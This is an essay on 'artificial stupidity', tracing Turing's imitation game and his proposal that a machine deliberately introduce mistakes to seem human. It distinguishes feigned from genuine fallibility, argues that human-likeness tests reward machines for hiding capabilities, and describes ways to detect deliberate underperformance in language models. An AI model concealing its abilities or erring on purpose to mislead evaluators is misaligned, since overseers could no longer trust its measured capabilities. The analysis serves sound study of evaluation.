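# Artificial stupidity: how tests of human-likeness reward a machine for hiding what it can do

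## Turing's imitation game and the machine that gets sums wrong on purpose

Artificial stupidity is the practice of building mistakes, delays or limits into a computer program so that it seems less able, or more human. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an article in the philosophy journal *Mind* that proposed what people now call the Turing test. Early in the article Turing, a British mathematician, gives an example of the kind of conversation he has in mind. A questioner asks a machine for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the machine declines, saying it never could write poetry. The questioner then asks it to add 34957 to 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. Finally, the questioner sets a small chess problem, and after 15 seconds the machine answers with a move that gives checkmate.

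The sum is wrong, because 34957 and 70764 make 105721. The pause is also odd for a machine. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then being designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing had put the time for adding two 32-digit binary numbers at 32 microseconds. At that speed, a machine could have done the addition more than 900,000 times during the pause. Turing does not comment on the error or the pause when they appear. Fourteen pages later, he explains why a machine might behave like this, in reply to people who thought that its accuracy would give it away.

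### The rules of the game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator (called the judge in later contests), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the judge guess wrong. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing supposes that her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then asks whether the judge would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

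Later in the article, Turing has a man take the woman's part. This gives the form of the test most people know, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and must say which is the machine. Some readers have thought the machine is supposed to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, who introduced the article in his 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*, finds that unlikely, because in Turing's other descriptions of the test the machine imitates a man or simply a brain.

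All communication is in typewritten text, ideally over a teleprinter. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The teleprinter hides faces and voices, but the interrogator can still notice whether a player answers a sum correctly and instantly or gets it wrong after half a minute.

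Turing also predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. (The scanned text of the article garbles the storage figure; *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reprints it cleanly.) That is at most 20 percentage points better than tossing a coin. In the article this is only a prediction, and the standard Turing sets is the comparison with the man and the woman. Later writers often treat the figure as a pass mark. *The Turing Deception* (Noever and Ciolino, 2022), for example, describes success as convincing a panel more than 30 per cent of the time.

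Turing says very little about how the machine should play. He concedes that its best strategy may be something other than imitating a person, but he thinks this is unlikely to matter much. He declines to go into the theory of the game and assumes that the machine should try to give the answers a man would naturally give. Under that assumption, the machine should give the right answer to a sum only if a person would have given it too.

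Turing saw that the game was lopsided. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, he wrote, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing also raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is quite unlike what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside because it need not trouble anybody if someone can build a machine that plays the game well. Copeland concludes that success in the game may be sufficient for thinking but cannot be necessary. A thinking machine would fail if it stood out in conversation for any reason.

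### "Machines cannot make mistakes"

About half of the article answers objections. One group takes the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", and Turing's examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. The claim that machines cannot make mistakes puzzles him, and he is tempted to retort, "Are they any the worse for that?"

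Turing then tries a more sympathetic reading. Perhaps the critic means that the judge could tell the machine from the man by setting them both arithmetic problems, and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right. It would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault in such a machine would probably show up as a bad decision about what sort of mistake to make.

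In his reply, Turing accepts the critic's main point, that accuracy gives the machine away, and has the machine hide its accuracy. He could instead have answered that a sensible judge should not hold good arithmetic against anyone, or that the human contestant might also be exceptionally quick and accurate at arithmetic. Turing's machine can still add, but it prints a different answer. It needs to be able to add to choose a misleading answer, or at least can choose one much better if it can.

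Turing finds even this reading of the objection not sympathetic enough, and argues that the objection confuses two kinds of mistake. *Errors of functioning* come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition cannot break down and so never make mistakes of this kind. *Errors of conclusion* arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false proposition commits one even if every valve and relay is working. Turing's first example is a machine that types "0 = 1" repeatedly. His less perverse example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which is bound to produce false results occasionally.

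So the claim that machines cannot make mistakes is true, in theory, of errors of functioning but false of errors of conclusion. The answer 105621 is an error of conclusion produced by faultless functioning, assuming the program was designed to produce it. A machine that reasons by induction and gets something wrong without being programmed to also commits an error of conclusion. Turing's distinction therefore does not separate a machine that withholds the right answer from one that never had it, even though he remarks near the end of the article that a machine taught as a child is taught would acquire human fallibility without special coaching.

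In his 1947 lecture, Turing had already defended machines that make mistakes. Critics cited results in mathematical logic to argue that any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not answer them, and they took this as proof of human superiority. Turing asked for "fair play". Mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, and their colleagues give them another chance, but a machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. The 1950 article thus addresses both the complaint that machines err where people do not and the complaint that they never err, but only the second calls for deliberate mistakes.

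### The tricks of 1952

Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on the Third Programme on 14 and 23 January. No recording survives, but the Turing Archive has two copies of the typescript under the same title. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the speakers read from prepared text. All four changed the script before the broadcast, Turing most of all, so the wording is probably close to what he wanted to say.

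Turing was blunter about deception than in print, saying that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man ...". His examples, which *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) takes from the transcript, are waiting a little before answering and making spelling mistakes. The delay had already appeared in the specimen dialogue. The spelling mistakes are new, and they extend the idea beyond arithmetic, since perfect spelling is as suspicious as perfect arithmetic over a long enough conversation.

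The discussion also covered whether a computer would be easy to spot because it is infallible. According to Proudfoot, Turing replied that the machine can use tricks to escape detection and that, in any case, "computing machines aren't really infallible at all". The two answers are in tension, since a machine that really is fallible has less need of tricks. Both points also appear in the 1950 article, several pages apart.

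By 1952, a jury had replaced the lone interrogator, and the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of it, according to the published summary of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Each jury would judge quite a number of times, and would sometimes be dealing with a man. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) describes this as a version in which the jury faces a single contestant, either human or machine. A juror who asks for a sum therefore has no second contestant's answer to compare, and has to rely on a general idea of how people do sums. Turing also wanted jurors who "should not be expert about machines" (quoted in *Passed the Turing Test*, 2024). Such people are the most likely to believe that computers never make mistakes, so a mistake is unusually effective at making a machine seem human.

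When Turing was asked how long it would be before a machine stood a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, he said at least 100 years. His 1950 forecast was about an easier version of the game, with five minutes of questioning.

Scholars disagree about how far Turing wanted the machine to rely on trickery. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that he did not encourage crude deception. It cites a 1951 radio talk in which he said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically grew into a form fixed beforehand. But that remark concerns how people may train a machine, not what a trained machine may type, so Turing could consistently forbid such training and still allow the machine to misspell a word on purpose.

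### Was 105621 intended?

Readers disagree about whether the wrong sum in the dialogue is one of these tricks or simply a mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* holds that a mathematician of Turing's brilliance is unlikely to have left it by accident, and calls it a kind of Easter egg for the alert reader. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) discusses the delay and the error together under the heading "Failing like a human". Noever and Ciolino treat the error as Turing's own. They put the same question to ChatGPT, which answered 105721, and found it ironic that the human author had given the incorrect reply, "without qualification".

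The typescript might settle the matter, but Copeland reports that it is lost. He also notes that the editor of *Mind* did not correctly handle all of the article's cross-references, so the printed text may not be reliable. The answer is off by exactly 100, as if somebody had forgotten to carry a one, which could be either a real human slip or a clever imitation of one.

The pause seems to me the best evidence that Turing intended the error. He wrote a human delay into the same line as the wrong sum, so he was thinking about disguise when he wrote it. I guess the error was deliberate, but it matters little, because he says outright in the passage about deadly accuracy that the machine would make mistakes on purpose.

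### From one reply to a general argument

Turing's machine can produce the correct sum, 105721, but it answers 105621. This gap is usually described as one between *capability*, what a system can do at its best, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. A judge at a teleprinter sees only performance. In most examinations this does little harm, because candidates want to do as well as they can. The imitation game, however, is what can be called a *human-likeness test*, which scores answers by how closely they resemble a person's, whether or not they are correct. Turing's reply leads to three claims about such tests, and each needs its own evidence.

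*A human-likeness test penalises a machine for being more accurate or faster than people.* *Learning to Play* (2026) uses an example like Turing's to show this, noting that doing complicated sums quickly and correctly is intelligent behaviour, but inhuman. A chess machine could likewise give itself away by playing much better than a person would. Kabbach goes further and argues that average, error-prone intelligence was Turing's target all along, citing a remark from his wartime visit to Bell Laboratories that all he was after was "just a *mediocre* brain". The penalty depends on the judges as much as on the rules, however, and won't apply in practice if they never ask for anything at which the machine excels, or if a perfect answer doesn't make them suspicious.

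A machine that is better than people must therefore hide its greater ability from the judge to pass. Turing's 1950 article gives an example, though he used it to answer a different objection. He imagines a digital computer trying to pass for a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives less exact results. When asked for the value of π, the computer should choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. About 45% of its answers would then be something other than 3.14, although it could calculate π far more precisely. A machine can also hide an ability by declining a task. The machine that says it never could write poetry may be telling the truth or hiding its skill, and the judge can't tell which from the refusal.

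The condition in this claim matters because a machine has nothing to hide if it is no better than a human at what the judge asks about, or if its builders have removed its superior skill rather than covered it up.

Selecting programs by such a test favours those that conceal what they can do. Selection means keeping, copying or reinforcing the programs that score well and dropping the rest. Turing describes such a process in the part of the article about teaching a "child-machine". He compares it to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and describes rewards that make a machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to them. He never connects this with the sums. But if the experimenter rewards answers for seeming human, the wrong answer 105621 after half a minute earns the reward and the correct answer 105721 given instantly does not, so the machine can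 learn to make mistakes without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

This is the least secure of the three claims. A program that cannot add and one that hides its ability to add may give the same answers, and a judge who scores only the answers will then reward them equally. The program that hides its ability comes out ahead only if that ability is useful in some other way, for example because other tasks require correct sums or because knowing the right answer helps it choose a believable wrong one.

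## Feigned mistakes and genuine fallibility

Suppose a judge gives Turing's sum to two machines and both answer 105621. The first machine computes 105721 with an ordinary adding circuit, and then extra code subtracts 100 before printing. The second machine learned addition imperfectly from worked examples and sometimes fails to carry. This time it did not carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. The judge cannot tell the machines apart from this answer alone.

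The first machine's answer is a *feigned mistake*, a wrong answer from a system that could have given the right one but is set up to withhold it. The second machine shows *genuine fallibility*, making mistakes that come from the limits of how it learns or reasons. Only the first machine conceals an ability, so it will add perfectly if its owner deletes the extra code, whereas the second machine needs more lessons.

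A mistake can be genuine even if the system could have got the answer right. Kabbach points out that even the best spellers misspell words they know perfectly well when they are tired or distracted. Such a slip is genuine fallibility because the speller isn't holding back the correct spelling. The second machine's dropped carry is also a slip if the machine usually gets sums like this right.

Turing's 1950 article describes a machine that makes mistakes on purpose and, eleven pages later, one that is genuinely fallible. He knew that the two descriptions were not obviously compatible.

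### Fallibility "without special 'coaching'"

Turing proposed a machine that feigns mistakes in answer to the critic who thinks deadly accuracy would unmask a computer. He introduced the genuinely fallible machine near the end of his paper, after proposing to build a simple child-machine and educate it. He favoured teaching partly because he wanted a quicker method than writing the whole program by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, if they threw nothing away.

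If we teach the machine its part in the imitation game, Turing writes, "human fallibility" is "likely to be omitted in a rather natural way", that is, "without special 'coaching'". He adds in brackets that the reader should reconcile this with the point of view on "pp. 24, 25".

The word "omitted" is puzzling. Taken literally, the sentence means that a taught machine would lack human fallibility, but in the next sentence Turing gives a reason to expect the opposite. Learnt processes, he says, never produce completely certain results, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. Bernardo Gonçalves, a researcher at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, addresses the problem in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* by adding words in square brackets. In his version, fallibility is omitted "[from the teaching]" and "[learned]" without special coaching, so the machine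 picks it up even though the teacher doesn't teach it.

The added words are Gonçalves's own, but they fit the context, because the remark about coaching would be pointless if the machine ended up with no fallibility. Alternatively, "omitted" may be a misprint, perhaps for "imitated", but the typescript is lost, so nobody can check. On either explanation, a taught machine makes mistakes without anyone training it to.

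The page numbers are also puzzling, since the article starts on page 433 of the journal. They look like typescript numbers that nobody updated. On page 450, Turing similarly cites "p. 21" for a statement by Jefferson that the journal printed on pages 445 and 446. Typescript pages 24 and 25 would then be roughly journal pages 448 and 449, which contain the reply about deliberate mistakes and the distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. That distinction already allows for a machine that errs because it learns, so it agrees with the coaching passage. The difficulty must therefore lie in the reply about deliberate mistakes, since a machine already made fallible by its education would seem to have no need to introduce them.

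Turing leaves the answer to the reader. He may have had two machines in mind, one that people program by hand and one that they teach. But a single machine could also need both kinds of mistake, depending on how much its builders put in at the start. Turing says the child-machine could be as simple as possible, or could have a complete system of logical inference built in. With logic built in, an important part of what the machine learns is which rule to apply when. Turing says these choices make the difference between a brilliant reasoner and a "footling" one, not between a sound reasoner and a fallacious one. Such a machine could say foolish things in conversation and presumably still never get a sum wrong, so it would have to fake its arithmetical mistakes. A machine that started nearly blank and learned arithmetic as a pupil does would need to fake fewer of them.

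### Mistakes as the price of intelligence

Turing had been connecting mistakes with intelligence since 1945, when he wrote in his design report for the Automatic Computing Engine that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes" (quoted in Copeland, 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He thought such a machine could probably play very good chess. Copeland suggests that Turing was thinking of heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to avoid examining every possibility and so sometimes gives a wrong answer. Turing knew the method from the bombe, the codebreaking machine he had helped to design during the war. A chess program that misses the best move in this way has failed to find it and isn't hiding what it can do.

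Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, an address to the London Mathematical Society, made a related point about mathematics. The background is a theorem he proved in 1936 about the limits of computing machines. The 1950 article illustrates it with the question of whether a machine, described in a standard form, will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Any machine that tries to answer questions of this type will, for at least one description, either give the wrong answer or never answer at all. That description has a fairly simple relation to the answering machine itself.

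A machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give none. In the lecture passage that Copeland reprints, Turing suggests that a designer could instead arrange for the machine to give "occasional wrong answers", which is the "fair play" he asked for. These mistakes are genuine, because the machine has no right answer to hide and is guessing where a machine built to avoid errors would give no answer.

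The theorem shows only that an infallible machine must leave some questions unanswered. Turing's conclusion in the same lecture, that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, needs the further premise that an intelligent machine should attempt questions it might get wrong. Turing supplied this premise in a typescript of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which Copeland also reprints. He argued that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on entirely new methods. He thought experience supported this, because the most reliable people seldom find really new methods.

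Turing remarks in his 1950 article that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. They reach this false conclusion without coaching, by generalising from the people they have met, which is a sensible way to learn.

The mistakes in these remarks are by-products of learning, searching and guessing, not attempts to look human, and a machine would make them even if no judge were present. Turing seems to have hoped to build a fallible learner, and to have let it feign mistakes as a tactic in the game.

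### Machines built to pass the test

Gonçalves goes further and claims that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He wants to separate Turing from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who described the conversation program ELIZA in 1966. Weizenbaum gave his program ready-made psychological prompts to find out whether people would attribute intelligence to something so simple. If programs like this could enter, Gonçalves argues, the judge would be like a physicist who must check for sabotage before running an experiment. He cites the coaching passage and Turing's warning about "a gross form of cheating" as evidence.

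Gonçalves credits the warning to the radio talk *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), but in Copeland's edition it appears in *A Heretical Theory*, where Turing discusses what would prove that a machine can simulate the human mind. He accepts that an elaborate enough machine could do well on any range of tests, but says this would hardly be adequate proof. Such a machine would be exposed because it would keep making the same sort of mistake and could not be corrected by argument. A machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive. But somebody could cheat by rigging its lessons, and Turing considers this almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine.

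To rule it out, Turing suggests dividing the work between two people. A schoolmaster teaches the machine but must not know in detail how it works. The mechanic who built the machine keeps it running but may not teach it. If the mechanic suspects a fault, he may return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Turing adds that this procedure would only test the mechanic's good faith, so he would not use it while the work was experimental.

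This text supports Gonçalves better than the coaching passage does. Turing evidently thought that success by a purpose-built machine proved less than success by one that had learned. But that is a view about how to interpret success, and the 1950 article has no rule excluding purpose-built machines from the game. The article suggests that they could play, since Turing describes the machine that would "deliberately introduce mistakes" as "programmed for playing the game", in a passage that Gonçalves doesn't discuss. Even the coaching sentence concerns a machine that people are preparing for the game. When Turing sets out which machines may take part, he restricts the game to digital computers and says nothing about their builders' intentions.

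The comparison with sabotage doesn't fit the game very well either. Player A is supposed to make the judge guess wrong, so the judge has to expect deception from the start. The first answer in Turing's article comes from a man who says that his hair is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long.

In Turing and Braithwaite's 1952 broadcast, Turing allowed tricks such as spelling mistakes when he was describing the test itself. Treating the deliberate mistakes as a debating move, and never part of a design, does not explain this. It would explain why feigned mistakes come up in his answers to objections, while natural ones come up in the part about building a machine. Gonçalves argues that Turing varied the game to make concessions to his critics, and the reply about arithmetic does start from a critic's assumption.

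The narrower claim that Turing expected a successful machine to have learned most of what it knew still holds. But learning does not guarantee that the machine's mistakes are genuine. A teacher who rewards human-seeming answers may train a machine to withhold correct sums, while an entirely hand-written program may make genuine mistakes because its rules of thumb are poor. The teacher may not know which kind of mistake the machine is making, since, as Turing observed, teachers of learning machines will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside.

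### Normal mistakes

Kabbach cares less about how a machine comes to make mistakes than about whether ordinary people make the same ones. He explains the idea of the average person through two nineteenth-century figures. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated the average as an ideal and individual differences as errors around it, much as astronomers treated differences between measurements of a star. The British eugenicist Francis Galton considered the average mediocre and admired some departures from it, above all genius. According to Kabbach, modern intelligence tests follow Galton. On his reading, Turing also considered the average mediocre but made it the target for machines.

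A machine designed to behave like an average person has to make mistakes, because average people make them. Kabbach uses the term "artificial smartness" for systems designed to be correct instead, to distinguish them from artificial intelligence in Turing's sense. He puts ChatGPT in this category. He leaves open whether language models could behave like average people, but claims that most of their users have little reason to want that.

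Kabbach's main example is spelling. He cites research in which only 10.7% of essays by native English speakers in two large examinations had no spelling mistakes. A system that never misspells a word is therefore unlike most people who write essays. But this depends on the task, because a system built to be correct will look normal where most people also get things right. Kabbach contrasts English spelling, which is irregular, with Serbo-Croatian, where letters and sounds match one to one.

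He therefore predicts that a system that aims at correctness may start out too poor to seem human, improve until it passes the test, and then fail because it has become too good. This assumes that its builders do nothing to disguise the improvement, but Turing's 1950 machine does disguise how capable it is.

Kabbach leaves open whether the machine's mistakes are feigned. He quotes Turing's remarks on deliberate mistakes and on infallibility to support the same conclusion, that the machine must err as people do. But the first remark is about a machine that hides a correct answer, while the second is about machines that risk being wrong. The judge may see no difference, though the builder would have to produce the two kinds of mistake in quite different ways.

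Kabbach suggests that people could train language models on text that contains mistakes, as long as they are the mistakes ordinary people make. Identifying those mistakes and rebuilding the training data to match would, in his view, be a serious scientific challenge. It is also unclear whether the resulting model would be fallible or would only imitate human mistakes.

### A model that copies its mistakes, and a model that plays a child

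A language model learns to continue text by predicting what comes next. If its training text often contains the misspelling "definately", the model may write "definately" too. The mistake is genuine if the correct spelling never appeared in that text and the model cannot work it out, because it has learned what it could from its examples.

A model whose training text includes both dictionaries and careless forum posts is harder to classify. It might write "definitely" in a formal letter and "definately" when it continues a forum post. It would be better to call this an imitated mistake and leave its cause open. The model can produce the correct spelling, so the mistake doesn't show a gap in what it learned. The mistake is also not much like a tired writer's slip, because it depends predictably on the setting. But if nobody set the model up to withhold the correct spelling, the mistake isn't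 feigned either.

One way to tell a feigned mistake from a genuine one is to change the setting. If the model also misspells the word in a spelling test, despite clear instructions to be accurate, and stops only after more training, that points to genuine fallibility. If it spells the word correctly as soon as somebody asks for correct spelling, it already had the capability. How the mistake got into the training text also matters. Builders who simply collected what people had written have made an imitator. The mistake counts as feigned if they added misspellings so that a capable model would fool a judge. This comes close to what Turing warned against in 1951, because they arranged the model's experience to produce a result they had already chosen. It would also suggest feigning if the model misspelled more often when the text gave signs that a judge was reading.

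In the second case, a capable model receives a *persona prompt*, an instruction that tells a language model what kind of person to play. Suppose the instruction is to play a seven-year-old, and the model answers 105621 or says that the numbers are too big. If it answers 105721 once the instruction is removed, it had the ability all along and the instruction explains the failure, so the mistake is feigned by the definition above. The mistake needn't mislead someone who asked for a story about a child, but it can mislead a judge who has never seen the instruction.

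Even then, the model may have worked out the correct total and replaced it with a childish one, or it may have written the sort of answer a child would give without ever doing the sum.

A longer test can sometimes show that a system used the right answers to choose wrong ones. If a system posing as a child answers 20 questions, each with two possible answers, random guessing would get about ten right and would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of getting them all wrong. A score of zero would therefore suggest that the system was using the right answers to avoid them. The questions need to be varied, because one misunderstanding can produce many wrong answers. A real child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will get many subtractions wrong without knowing the right answers.

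A score near ten is much less informative. The system might not have the answers, or it might have them and choose at random anyway, as Turing's digital computer does when it imitates a less exact machine's value for π. An examiner would have to look at the computation as well as the answers to tell which. This would be easy with the first of the two adding machines, because its store holds 105721 before the extra piece of program subtracts 100. With a language model, the examiner would need a way to recognise the correct total among its internal calculations, and failing to find it would not prove it was absent.

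## Why being too accurate counts against a machine

Turing's judge sees only the typed answers. How suspicious the judge should be of a correct answer depends on how often people get the question right and how often a machine would. The invented numbers below show how a judge who weighs evidence consistently would treat a machine that never gets a sum wrong.

### Twenty sums

Suppose people get a certain kind of sum right 95% of the time. An honest machine, one that always prints the answer it computes, gets it right every time. The judge faces one hidden contestant, as in the 1952 version of the game, and starts with even odds that it is a machine. She sets 20 of these sums, and the contestant answers them all correctly.

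A person would get a perfect score with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, and the honest machine with probability 1. A perfect score is therefore about 2.8 times as probable from the machine as from a person. The judge should multiply her starting odds by this figure, called the *likelihood ratio*. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.8 to 1, so she should now think it about 74% likely that the contestant is a machine.

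That is fairly weak evidence, because more than a third of people would also have got all 20 right. The judge would need 58 right answers in a row to be 95% sure.

A single mistake changes the odds much more. People get 5% of the sums wrong and the honest machine gets none wrong, so the likelihood ratio for a mistake is zero, and multiplying by it reduces the odds that the contestant is a machine to zero. If the judge is certain that machines never err, one wrong sum is enough to convince her that Turing's machine is human, and nothing it types later can change her mind.

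In the version with two contestants, the judge can compare their answers. If only one makes a mistake, she takes that one to be the person. If neither does, she has to guess. If the person gets each sum right 95% of the time, they make at least one mistake over 20 sums in 64% of games, so the judge identifies the honest machine in 82% of games, including lucky guesses. Turing's specimen dialogue allows about half a minute per sum, or ten sums in five minutes. With ten sums, she is right in 70% of games. This matches the limit in Turing's forecast only by coincidence, since the 95% is made up.

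These figures assume that the machine takes as long to answer as a person would. If only one person in a thousand could type the answer within a second and the machine always did, its first answer alone would make the odds 1,000 to 1 that it was a machine.

### The evidence in each question

The same reasoning works for any level of accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that a person answers a question correctly and *q* the probability that the machine does, and suppose that the judge knows both. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of *q*/*p*, and a wrong one has a ratio of (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge can add up the evidence from separate questions. When the contestant is the machine, the average evidence per question is

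*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the second term counts as zero if *q* is 1. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, because both ratios are then 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. It rises as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. A judge who starts with even odds needs a total of about 2.9 to be 95% sure that she is talking to a machine.

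| People's accuracy (*p*) | Machine's accuracy (*q*) | Average evidence per question | Questions needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | about 58 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.14 | about 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.001 | about 2,600 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.3 | 2 |

The test penalizes a machine for differing from people. People get easy sums right 95% of the time, so a machine can't do much better than they do. A machine that is right only 80% of the time therefore stands out more than one that is always right, and one that is right about 87% of the time stands out roughly as much as a perfect one.

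Hard questions can give a judge much stronger evidence. If only one person in ten can do a sum, one right answer makes the odds 10 to 1 that the respondent is a machine, and a second makes them 100 to 1. For a machine that is always right, the formula reduces to ln(1/*p*), which grows without limit as the question gets harder. The hard questions that help the best candidates pull ahead in an ordinary examination therefore make a superhuman machine easiest to catch in the imitation game.

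Right answers count against the machine only because Turing's judge is trying to work out whether the contestant is a machine. An ordinary examiner wants to know whether a candidate can add, and 20 right answers make that more probable. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) similarly treats a system's performance on a language test as evidence for or against the hypothesis that it understands language under stated conditions, and says that an observer accepts the hypothesis once its probability passes a threshold. In Turing's test, the same 20 answers also make it more probable that the contestant is a machine, so an honest machine cannot show that it can add without looking more like a machine.

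### A judge who expects mistakes

So far we have assumed the judge believes that machines never err. But a judge who has read Turing's article would know that a machine might make mistakes on purpose. Suppose the judge thinks that half of all machines answer as accurately as they can and the other half deliberately make mistakes at the human rate of 5%.

A perfect score on 20 sums now raises the probability that the test-taker is a machine to about 65%, instead of the earlier 74%. Any mistake rules out only the honest half of the machines, so the probability drops to 33% rather than zero. If the judge thinks only one machine in ten is honest, the probabilities are 54% after a perfect score and 47% after a score with mistakes.

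As the judge learns that machines make mistakes on purpose, mistakes become weaker evidence that a contestant is human. But the machine still can't safely stop making them. As long as the judge believes that even a few machines don't fake mistakes, a perfect score looks more suspicious than one with mistakes.

The exception is a judge who is certain that every machine feigns mistakes at exactly the human rate. She learns nothing from the sums, so a machine could answer them perfectly without arousing her suspicion, though probably not for long. A person would get 200 of these sums right in a row about once in 28,500 attempts, and a sensible judge would start to doubt her theory about machines before she believed a person had been that lucky. If many machines stopped feigning, judges who learned the results of earlier games would also notice that perfect scores came mostly from machines. The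 arrangement is stable only if machines keep making mistakes at the human rate and judges learn nothing from those mistakes.

A judge can also be too suspicious. Suppose she believes that machines make too many deliberate mistakes and get 10% of the sums wrong. Each mistake now doubles the odds that she is talking to a machine, whereas 20 right answers reduce the probability to about 25%. To convince this judge that it is human, the machine should give the right answers.

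Turing wanted the machine's mistakes to be "calculated to confuse the interrogator". Which mistakes will do that evidently depends on what the interrogator believes about machines, since the same 20 right answers make one judge suspicious and reassure another. This fits an interpretation that Sugawara and Tsugita take from Diane Proudfoot, that the game tests how the interrogator responds rather than whether the machine can do a particular task.

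### Turing's "very strong" objection

On arithmetic, a machine can pass for a man more easily than a man can pass for a machine, provided that its program allows it to mislead the judge. The formula shows how large the difference is, although Turing acknowledged that critics might think the odds "weighted too heavily against the machine". If real machines never get a sum wrong, the man's first mistake proves that he isn't one, and the average evidence against him per question is infinite. He cannot avoid this by simply deciding to be accurate. The average evidence against a perfect machine posing as a man is only 0.05 per easy sum, and the machine can reduce this to zero by getting 5% of them wrong.

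Turing called the objection that a machine might think too differently from humans to pass his test "a very strong one". The objection applies to more than arithmetic. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends his decision to set it aside. Some critics find it chauvinistic to require an intelligent thing to hold a conversation with humans. *The Turing Test* argues, much as Copeland does, that Turing treats passing as good grounds for attributing intelligence, not as a requirement. Its example of an intelligent machine that would fail is one that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. The judge could identify it by asking "Are you a machine?", because only the human player, who is supposed to help her, would say no.

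This is a good defence of concluding that a machine that passes the game can think. But an honest machine still fails, even though Turing doesn't conclude from the failure that it can't think. The failure starts to matter when people use the result to award a prize, rank programs or decide which one to develop further.

The penalty for accuracy matters even more if people treat the game as a definition of intelligence. Blay Whitby, a British philosopher of computing, warns against this in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1996). He argues that commentators changed Turing's proposal by renaming the imitation game the "Turing test", which made it sound more like an operational definition that equates intelligence with passing. Under that definition, a machine could count as unintelligent because it was too good at sums. Turing twice calls the game "our test" in his 1950 article,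 so Whitby isn't quite right that he was always careful to speak of a game. But Turing never says in the article that a thinking machine must pass.

The cognitive scientist Robert French expected the objection to apply to practically every machine. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that no computer could pass a rigorous version of the test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. *Turing Test* (Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000), a survey of the first 50 years of debate, explains the method behind this claim, which French introduced in a 1990 article. The judge surveys a group of people before the game and then compares the contestants' answers with theirs. For example, people recognise "salt" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "pepper" than if they have just seen "shoe". They also tend to agree that "Flugblogs" would be a poor name for a breakfast cereal,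 even if they cannot explain why.

French's judge has measured people's responses, whereas the judge with the sums had to guess them. A machine cannot be too accurate about breakfast cereals, because there is no correct answer, only typical and untypical ones. A machine that knows the right answers to sums can match people's accuracy by getting a suitable share of them wrong, but to match people's associations it has to know what they are. Its builders could copy French's survey, but that would not help with made-up words that the survey left out.

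### Talents that a machine must hide

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford took Turing to have proposed the imitation game as a definite goal for research. They thought the field should abandon that goal.

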